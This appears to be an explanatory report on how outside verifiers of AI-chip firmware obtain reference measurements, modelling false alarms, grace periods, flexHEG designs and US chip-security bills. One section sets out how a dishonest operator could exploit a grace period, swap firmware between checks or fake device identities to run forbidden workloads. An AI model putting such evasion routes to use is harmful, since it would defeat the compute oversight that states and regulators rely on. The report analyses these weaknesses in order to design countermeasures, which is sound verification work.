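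1. It downloads the source code and build instructions for a release.
2. It compiles the firmware itself.
3. It hashes the result, or calculates the measurement that a device should report.
4. It compares that value with the vendor's manifest, or uses it directly if no manifest has arrived.

If an attacker had tampered with the vendor's build system, the two values would differ. A signature could not reveal the tampering, because the vendor would have signed the tampered file. Building from source could also shorten the lag, since the verifier needs only the source code and time to compile it. Microsoft's *Audit* documentation for CCF lists reproducible builds of the framework's packages among its auditing tools.

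Reproducing a build does not show that the source code is harmless, so somebody still has to read it. Reproduction also requires the vendor to release the source, which is a large obstacle for proprietary firmware. Bakos Lang and colleagues recommend open source and reproducible builds for every part of WhatsApp's service. For parts that must stay private, they suggest depositing a copy with a third party, so that an investigator could later establish exactly what had been running. Google takes a partial step by letting anyone download the VM firmware by its digest, hash it and study the file. Google Cloud also publishes sample code that shows how it derives the expected measurements.

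A Verifier can also combine signatures with exact hashes. It could accept a signed but unlisted release for seven days, then require a published hash. A manifest published two days late would then cause no false alarms. Someone who stole the signing key could use each implant for only a week but could then sign another, so the Verifier would also need to limit how often a machine can use the exception.

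| Approach | What the Verifier stores | What a new release costs the Verifier | What it has to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Every accepted hash | At least one new entry, in time | The source of the hashes | False alarms when an entry is late |
| Event-log policy | Rules, and hashes for some entries | Nothing, or one entry, depending on the rule | The log parser and knowledge of vendors' formats | Many firmware entries are hard to interpret |
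| Signed baseline | The signer's public key | Nothing; the signer approves each set of values | The signer and its key | Old baselines pass unless they expire |
| Signer plus minimum SVN | The issuer, product name and minimum | Nothing, or a download; a higher minimum after a security fix | The vendor's key and its SVNs | A stolen key can approve anything |
| Per-file signatures | One public key | Nothing | The signer, and the enclave in TSR's case | Old signed files still pass; no firmware |
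| Signature plus public log | The signer's and the log's public keys | Nothing, if the receipt comes with the release | The log's operator and the people who watch the log | Reveals a bad release but does not block it |
| Exact matching with reproducible builds | Every accepted hash | One build and one new entry | The source code and build tools | Needs source code that vendors rarely release |

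## How quickly must an outside verifier of AI chips learn new measurements?

An outside Verifier usually needs each new measurement before the first chip installs the firmware. If the measurement arrives later, it must come within minutes, or at most a few hours, so that very few honest chips fail in the meantime.

An outside Verifier is a regulator, treaty body or other third party that checks AI chips it does not run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check compliance with AI rules, calls the party being checked the "Prover". The Prover can be a company or a government, and the Verifier chooses how often to check its compliance.

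An operator that checks its own fleet knows which updates it has planned and can pause a rollout when something looks wrong. An outside Verifier sees only that a chip has reported an unknown hash. It can ask the operator, but a dishonest operator would say the firmware is new, just as an honest one would. The operator's own safeguards may not help either. Google's automatic halt, for example, depends on Google's own checks, which could keep passing while an outside Verifier's checks failed.

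### Failures during a steady rollout

Suppose an operator updates N devices at a steady rate over R days. The Verifier checks each device k times a day and learns the new reference value L days after the first device updates. We assume for now that L, the reference-value lag, is at most R.

The operator updates N/R devices a day, so after t days N·t/R devices have the new firmware. All of them fail their checks until the value arrives. Just before it does,

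failing devices = N·L/R

The number of failing devices rises in a straight line from zero, so on average it is half that final figure. Over L days, with k checks a day,

failed checks = k × L × N·L/(2R) = k·N·L²/(2R)

The example below assumes 100,000 devices, a ten-day rollout, hourly checks (k = 24) and a lag of two days.

| Days since the first update | Devices failing | Failed checks so far |
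|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 120,000 |
| 1.5 | 15,000 | 270,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 480,000 |

Halving the lag halves the number of failing devices but removes three quarters of the failed checks, because L is squared in the second formula. If the lag is longer than the rollout, all N devices fail, and the total number of failed checks becomes k·N·(L − R/2). A 15-day lag would produce 24 million failed checks.

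Public sources support only some of these inputs.

| Input | Assumed value | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Devices (N) | 100,000 | *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers clusters of thousands of chips and suggests that a threshold of hundreds of thousands may be practical |
| Rollout (R) | 10 days | Up to about a month for Cloudflare's servers, about 9 hours for a 24-server Oxide rack |
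| Checks per day (k) | 24 | No rate known; Google checks a machine just before giving it work |
| Lag (L) | 2 days | None known |

The two rollout figures come from general-purpose servers, and AI accelerators may update faster or slower.

### How short the lag has to be

Let α be the largest share of devices that the Verifier will allow to fail because of a late value. The failing share just before the value arrives is L/R, so

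L ≤ α·R

With α = 0.1% and a ten-day rollout, the limit is 0.01 days, or 14.4 minutes. The number of devices does not matter.

| Rollout | α = 0.1% | α = 1% | α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.4 minutes | 14.4 minutes | 1.2 hours |
| 10 days | 14.4 minutes | 2.4 hours | 12 hours |
| 30 days | 43 minutes | 7.2 hours | 36 hours |

A Verifier that fetches new values once a day can wait up to 24 hours for them, so it is certain to meet only the limit in the bottom right corner. Hourly fetching meets five of the nine limits, provided the vendor has already published the values.

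The formula counts every device with unlisted firmware, whether or not the Verifier has checked it yet. In 14.4 minutes, 100 devices would update, but with hourly checks only about 12 of them would have failed a check by then. A Verifier that checks rarely will see fewer alarms than the formula suggests.

The choice of α is hard to settle, and one consideration is that large AI jobs depend on many chips at once. A Prover could mix chips that lack the required monitoring into a cluster, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that compliant chips check each other to prevent this. One unlisted chip might then hold up a whole job. If 0.1% of chips were failing and scattered at random, a job on 1,000 chips would have a 37% chance of avoiding them all (0.999^1000), and a job on 5,000 chips would have less than a 1% chance. An operator that updates whole clusters together would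 have fewer jobs disrupted, since the failing chips would be in the same clusters.

Lost computing time gives a much looser limit. The DGX B300 received six updates in about nine months, or about eight a year. If each update had a two-day lag and every failing device stood idle, the example fleet would lose N·L²/(2R) = 20,000 device-days per update. That is 160,000 a year, or 0.44% of the fleet's capacity.

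In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a design for building a checking processor into AI hardware, Petrie and Aarne (2025) roughly guess that a cost increase of 1 to 2% would typically be a significant burden, or 5% if regulations require the system. Keeping lost capacity below 1% would allow a lag of about three days.

The two targets differ by a factor of about 300. The three-day limit looks generous because it averages the loss over a year, but by the end of those three days 30% of the fleet would be failing at once. The stricter target seems the better guide for chips that run large jobs.

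### When the operator updates a small group first

Many operators update a small group of devices first and wait before updating the rest. Let s be the share of devices in the first group, which the operator updates all at once, and H the number of days it waits. If the verifier learns the new measurement within H days, at most s·N devices fail.

Suppose the operator first updates 50 of the 100,000 devices (s = 0.05%) and waits three days before updating the rest. If the verifier receives the new value at the end of the third day, hourly checks will have failed 24 × 50 × 3 = 3,600 times, but with alarms on only 50 devices.

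After the wait, the remaining devices update over R days and the failing share starts to climb from s. The full limit is

L ≤ H + R·(α − s)/(1 − s)

With α = 0.1% and R = 10, the second term is 7.2 minutes, so almost all of the available time comes from the three-day wait.

If the first group's share of the fleet, s, is larger than the limit α, updating that group breaks the limit immediately, so the verifier needs the new reference value beforehand. For example, a first group of 200 devices in a fleet of 100,000 is 0.2%, which exceeds a limit of 0.1%. A first group large enough to include every hardware variant may well exceed such a strict limit.

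The waiting time protects the Verifier only if the operator keeps to it. An agreement could require the operator to wait until the Verifier confirms that it accepts the first group's measurements. A slow Verifier would then delay the rollout but would cause at most s·N false alarms. It is unclear whether any operator has accepted such a condition. The values of s and H here are assumptions, since no large operator has published both for its AI chips.

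### Vendor publication, operator notice or a grace period

The outside Verifier can get the value from the vendor or the operator, or it can tolerate unknown firmware for a limited time.

| Method | When it prevents false alarms | What a dishonest operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor publication | The manifest comes out before the firmware | Little, without the vendor's help |
| Operator notice | The notice arrives early enough for the Verifier to process it | Declare firmware that breaks the rules |
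| Grace period | The lag is shorter than the grace period | Run unlisted firmware until the period ends |

Vendor publication needs the least cooperation from the operator. If the manifest is already public, a Verifier that looks up unknown versions on demand can accept a new release within seconds. But a treaty body may not trust the vendor. A chip designer can normally sign firmware updates, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that an untrusted designer could abuse this authority. The paper suggests that the parties will need a secure way to revoke keys.

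Operator notice works even when no vendor publishes measurements. The operator sends the Verifier the new measurement, the device type and the earliest installation date. If the operator gives A days' notice and the Verifier takes P days to process it, the lag is P − A. Suppose the Verifier approves new values once a week and needs two days for its review. Processing then takes up to 7 + 2 = 9 days, so ten days' notice is enough. With eight days' notice, the lag could be one day, and 10,000 of the example devices could be failing by the end of that day.

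An operator usually tests firmware before a rollout, so it should know the new measurements before the Verifier needs them. If it generates them automatically, as Google does, it could send the Verifier a copy at the same time.

A notice commits the operator to a particular hash, but it does not show that the firmware is acceptable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes four steps for securing each layer of the technology. The owner discloses the design, and the Verifier then confirms that it is authentic, tests it for vulnerabilities and gets any flaws fixed. The paper warns that this may be slow and expensive. If a full review took 30 days, the Verifier would need 30 days' notice or would have to accept the declared hash provisionally and finish the review later.

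Some data centres may have no internet connection, for security reasons. If the Verifier's equipment is inside such a building and somebody brings in new reference values once a week, the lag can reach seven days. In the example, 70,000 devices would fail a total of 5.9 million checks. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering operating licences to isolated chips through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. The same link could carry reference values in without letting any data out.

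### Urgent security patches

An urgent patch shortens R. If the operator patches all its devices within a day and α is 0.1%, the Verifier has 86 seconds to learn the new measurements. If the operator patches everything at once, any lag makes every device fail verification.

A rule that required ten days' notice would make an operator choose between leaving a known hole open and failing attestation. The rule therefore needs an exception for urgent fixes. One version would accept an unlisted release immediately if all of these hold:

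- The vendor's signature is valid for that type of device.
- The release's security version number (SVN) is higher than that of any listed release.
- The vendor or operator supplies the hash within a fixed time, such as three days.

The second condition stops an operator from using the exception to reinstall an old, vulnerable release, though a stolen signing key would still defeat it.

Vendors can also help by publishing the manifest shortly before the patch. Attackers would learn that a fix was coming, but they could not work out from a hash what the patch fixed. Once the patch is out, they can compare it with the old firmware anyway.

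An urgent patch also makes it harder to decide when to stop accepting the old release. If the rollout takes ten days, a verifier that rejects the vulnerable release at once would fail nearly the whole fleet on the first day, while one that waits for the rollout to finish would accept that release for ten more days.

### Firmware that only the operator has

Large operators sometimes use their own components. According to Petrie and Aarne, Amazon replaces the network card with its own in its NVL72 systems, which are NVIDIA's racks of 72 connected GPUs. NVIDIA's manifests could cover the GPUs in such a rack, but only Amazon could supply reference values for the card.

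An operator that supplies its own reference values is both the Reference Value Provider and the party under inspection. Its notice of new firmware can arrive on time and the hash can match even if the firmware breaks the rules, so the Verifier needs separate evidence about what the firmware does.

If the operator is willing to show its source code, the Verifier can build the firmware itself and compare the hashes. If not, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* offers another option, which it discusses for the case where the Verifier does not trust the chip designer's measurements. The two sides jointly emulate a compliant start-up inside protected hardware and record the measurements that it produces. For operator-built firmware, the procedure might run as follows:

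1. Both sides inspect and approve the emulator, which imitates the device's start-up.
2. The operator loads its firmware in encrypted form, and only the protected hardware can decrypt it.
3. The emulator checks the firmware against the agreed rules and calculates the measurements that a real device would report.
4. It releases the measurements and the result of the checks, but not the firmware.

The third step is the hardest because someone has to turn "compliant" into tests that a program can run. Without those tests, the procedure shows only that a hash belongs to some secret file. The emulator also has to behave exactly like the real device, or it will produce reference values that no honest device can match. Both sides would have to repeat the procedure for every release, so the operator would need to allow time for it before each rollout.

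The emulator could not detect a problem in the lowest layers of a real chip. Malicious firmware could report false measurements of itself, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests taking a sample of chips and physically examining the memory that holds their first start-up code. Manufacturers often burn that code in permanently. Its reference value then never goes out of date, but nobody can patch a flaw in it.

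### Keeping unreleased versions secret

An operator may not want to announce that it is testing new firmware, because doing so could reveal a coming product, a new kind of hardware or a vulnerability the vendor has not yet disclosed.

The hash reveals very little. Nobody can reconstruct the firmware from a SHA-512 digest, although someone who already has a copy of the file could confirm that it matches. The notice can omit the version number if the Verifier compares only hashes, but the timing and the type of device remain visible.

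The operator could hide the timing by sending a notice every Monday, with random digests in weeks without new firmware. A random digest matches no real firmware, so accepting it does no harm. But the Verifier cannot distinguish a random digest from the hash of a secret, forbidden release. It would have to limit how many digests each operator can submit and require the operator to explain any digest that a chip later reports.

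A Verifier with a list of unreleased hashes for several rival companies is also a target for spies. Each operator could instead send its hash automatically on installation day, just before the first device updates. This works only if the Verifier accepts the hash without human review.

### How a dishonest operator could use a grace period

A grace period removes false alarms if it lasts at least as long as the lag. If it is shorter, for example one day when the lag is two, the result depends on when the grace period starts.

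| Clock starts when | Devices failing at the end of day 2 | Failed checks |
|---|---|---|
| Each device first reports the new hash | 10,000 | 120,000 |
| Any device in the fleet first reports it | 20,000 | 360,000 |

These figures assume that the Verifier notices each update immediately. Starting a separate clock for each device is easier on honest operators, but it lets a dishonest operator extend the period. By moving 100,000 devices to forbidden firmware over ten days, such an operator could keep that firmware somewhere in the fleet for 11 days, compared with one day under a single clock for the fleet.

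A clock for each device also requires an identity that the operator cannot fake. Otherwise, the operator could pass one device off as another and restart its clock. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that ordinary serial numbers are not secure enough against a determined adversary. It rates secure chip identities as highly feasible within one to three years.

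A seven-day grace period would allow the following:

1. The operator installs forbidden firmware on all 100,000 chips, assuming that it can get the chips to accept it.
2. The Verifier sees an unlisted hash, and the operator blames a late manifest.
3. The operator runs a forbidden workload for seven days.
4. It reinstalls the listed firmware, and every check passes again.

Over a seven-day grace period, the workload would have used 700,000 chip-days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* defines large-scale computation as what thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months. For example, 5,000 chips running for 90 days would use 450,000 chip-days, so a single grace period would be long enough for a large-scale violation. With eight releases a year, the operator could try this eight times.

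A limit measured in chip-days would be better than one measured in days. An honest operator with a two-day lag uses 20,000 chip-days of grace per release, or 160,000 a year. A yearly allowance of 200,000 would cover that and stay below half of the 450,000 in the example. But an honest operator with a million chips and the same lag would use 1.6 million a year, so it would have to shorten its lag to stay within the allowance.

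The Verifier should also demand an explanation for every unlisted hash, even after the hash disappears from the fleet. Otherwise the operator in the example could avoid explaining it by reinstalling the old firmware. With this rule, the grace period delays discovery of a violation but does not erase the evidence.

An operator might also swap firmware between checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requesting attestations at random times, or building a counter into the chip that goes up for every clock cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware. Random requests require a live connection, which an isolated data centre may not allow. The counter could be read later, but it would need new hardware and would miss forbidden firmware that has a valid signature.

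How much delay is safe also depends on what a violator could achieve in that time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers whether a state could gain a decisive advantage before others could respond. If verification were nearly immediate, the state might have only hours, and the report did not consider it particularly plausible in 2025 that a state could gain such an advantage so quickly. A seven-day grace period would give the state much more time.

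### What flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would change

The most detailed proposals about firmware updates concern flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting an AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor checks how the chip is used and can sign claims about it without revealing the details. It can optionally block forbidden uses as well.

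In this design, outside parties have to approve the guarantee processor's firmware before a device will install it. Petrie and Aarne give the procedure:

1. The device calculates the SHA-256 hash of the new firmware.
2. It checks each signature on that hash against a list of authorised signers, and counts each signer only once.
3. It installs the firmware if at least k of the n signers have approved.

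Every party that signs a release must already have its hash, so a Verifier among the signers can have its reference value before the first device updates. If approval needs only five of seven parties, however, the other two could still learn the hash only after devices have updated. The basic arrangement in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* would prevent this by requiring every approver to sign a new release, but any one of them could then block an update, including an urgent one.

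This covers only the guarantee processor. The AI chip's own firmware would keep changing on the vendor's schedule. One version of the design puts the guarantee processor on the path data takes into and out of the chip, so the processor can treat the chip as a black box. A Verifier that relied on this version might need fewer reference values for the chip's own firmware.

The proposals do give time limits for installing updates:

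- Petrie and colleagues give every three months as an example of how often a device might have to install new firmware or stop working. The interval is adjustable.
- *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also uses three months, but suggests about one month for the first versions, so that developers can fix early bugs quickly.
- Petrie and Aarne describe licences that name a minimum firmware version. A device with a three-month licence could ignore an update for up to three months.

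These limits set how long old firmware can stay in use. If a new release came out every month and each stayed in use for three months, the Verifier would need to accept three releases at once.

If the approvers cannot agree on the next release, some share of them, such as a majority, could extend the current one. An extension adds no new hash, but the Verifier has to learn about it or it will reject devices that are still entitled to run the old release. A few approvers could also abuse extensions by agreeing to a stricter release in public and secretly extending the old one for their own data centres. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder. Devices could also attest to their firmware version, but a state could claim that any chips that don't attest were lost in transit.

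If updates are voluntary, a state could wait until its rivals had installed a stricter release and then use its own old firmware to break the new rules. Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates sufficient for a system that only reports what chips are doing, since the attestation shows which set of rules applies, but not for one that has to enforce the new rules.

Petrie and Aarne list rare false positives as a design goal but give no number for "rare". Neither the flexHEG proposals nor *Verifying International Agreements on AI* appears to set a deadline for giving an outside Verifier new reference values. The update schedules come closest, but they cover when the device's owner should install firmware, so a Verifier could still receive the hash too late.

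FlexHEGs are also at an early stage. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use. In 2025, they estimated that versions built into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other hardware in frontier AI development. They aimed to have a system ready for large-scale use by 2027, which would probably mean adding parts to existing designs.

### The chip-security bills in the US Congress

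The Chip Security Act is about where chips are, and it aims to stop them from being smuggled to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

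Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Congress was still considering the bill on 3 December, along with related bills. One advocate of the measures estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of them would pass.

The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism can be "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled", or physical, such as periodic inspections. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the main options as inspections, company attestations and location signals. The attestations are presumably statements by the company, rather than signed measurements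 from a chip.

If a location check ran in firmware and the Commerce Department wanted proof that its code was genuine, every update to that code would need a new reference value, as with any other firmware check. The committee text that Rehman quotes does not mention reference values or a deadline for supplying them.

An amendment from June 2026, posted on the House Rules Committee's website, comes closest to setting a grace period. Its passage on reporting diverted chips, which also covers evidence of tampering, allows for "reasonable time for persons to verify or repair the chip security mechanism" but doesn't give a number of days. If regulators treated an unknown firmware hash as evidence of tampering, a late reference value could lead to reports about thousands of chips that no one had tampered with. The rules would therefore need to set how long an operator or vendor has to explain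 an unknown hash.

Some location checks may begin even without the law. Around the start of December, NVIDIA said it would require certain cloud providers outside the US to use its location-tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. It is unclear whether that technology checks firmware measurements, or how NVIDIA would handle a chip whose firmware is newer than its list of reference measurements.
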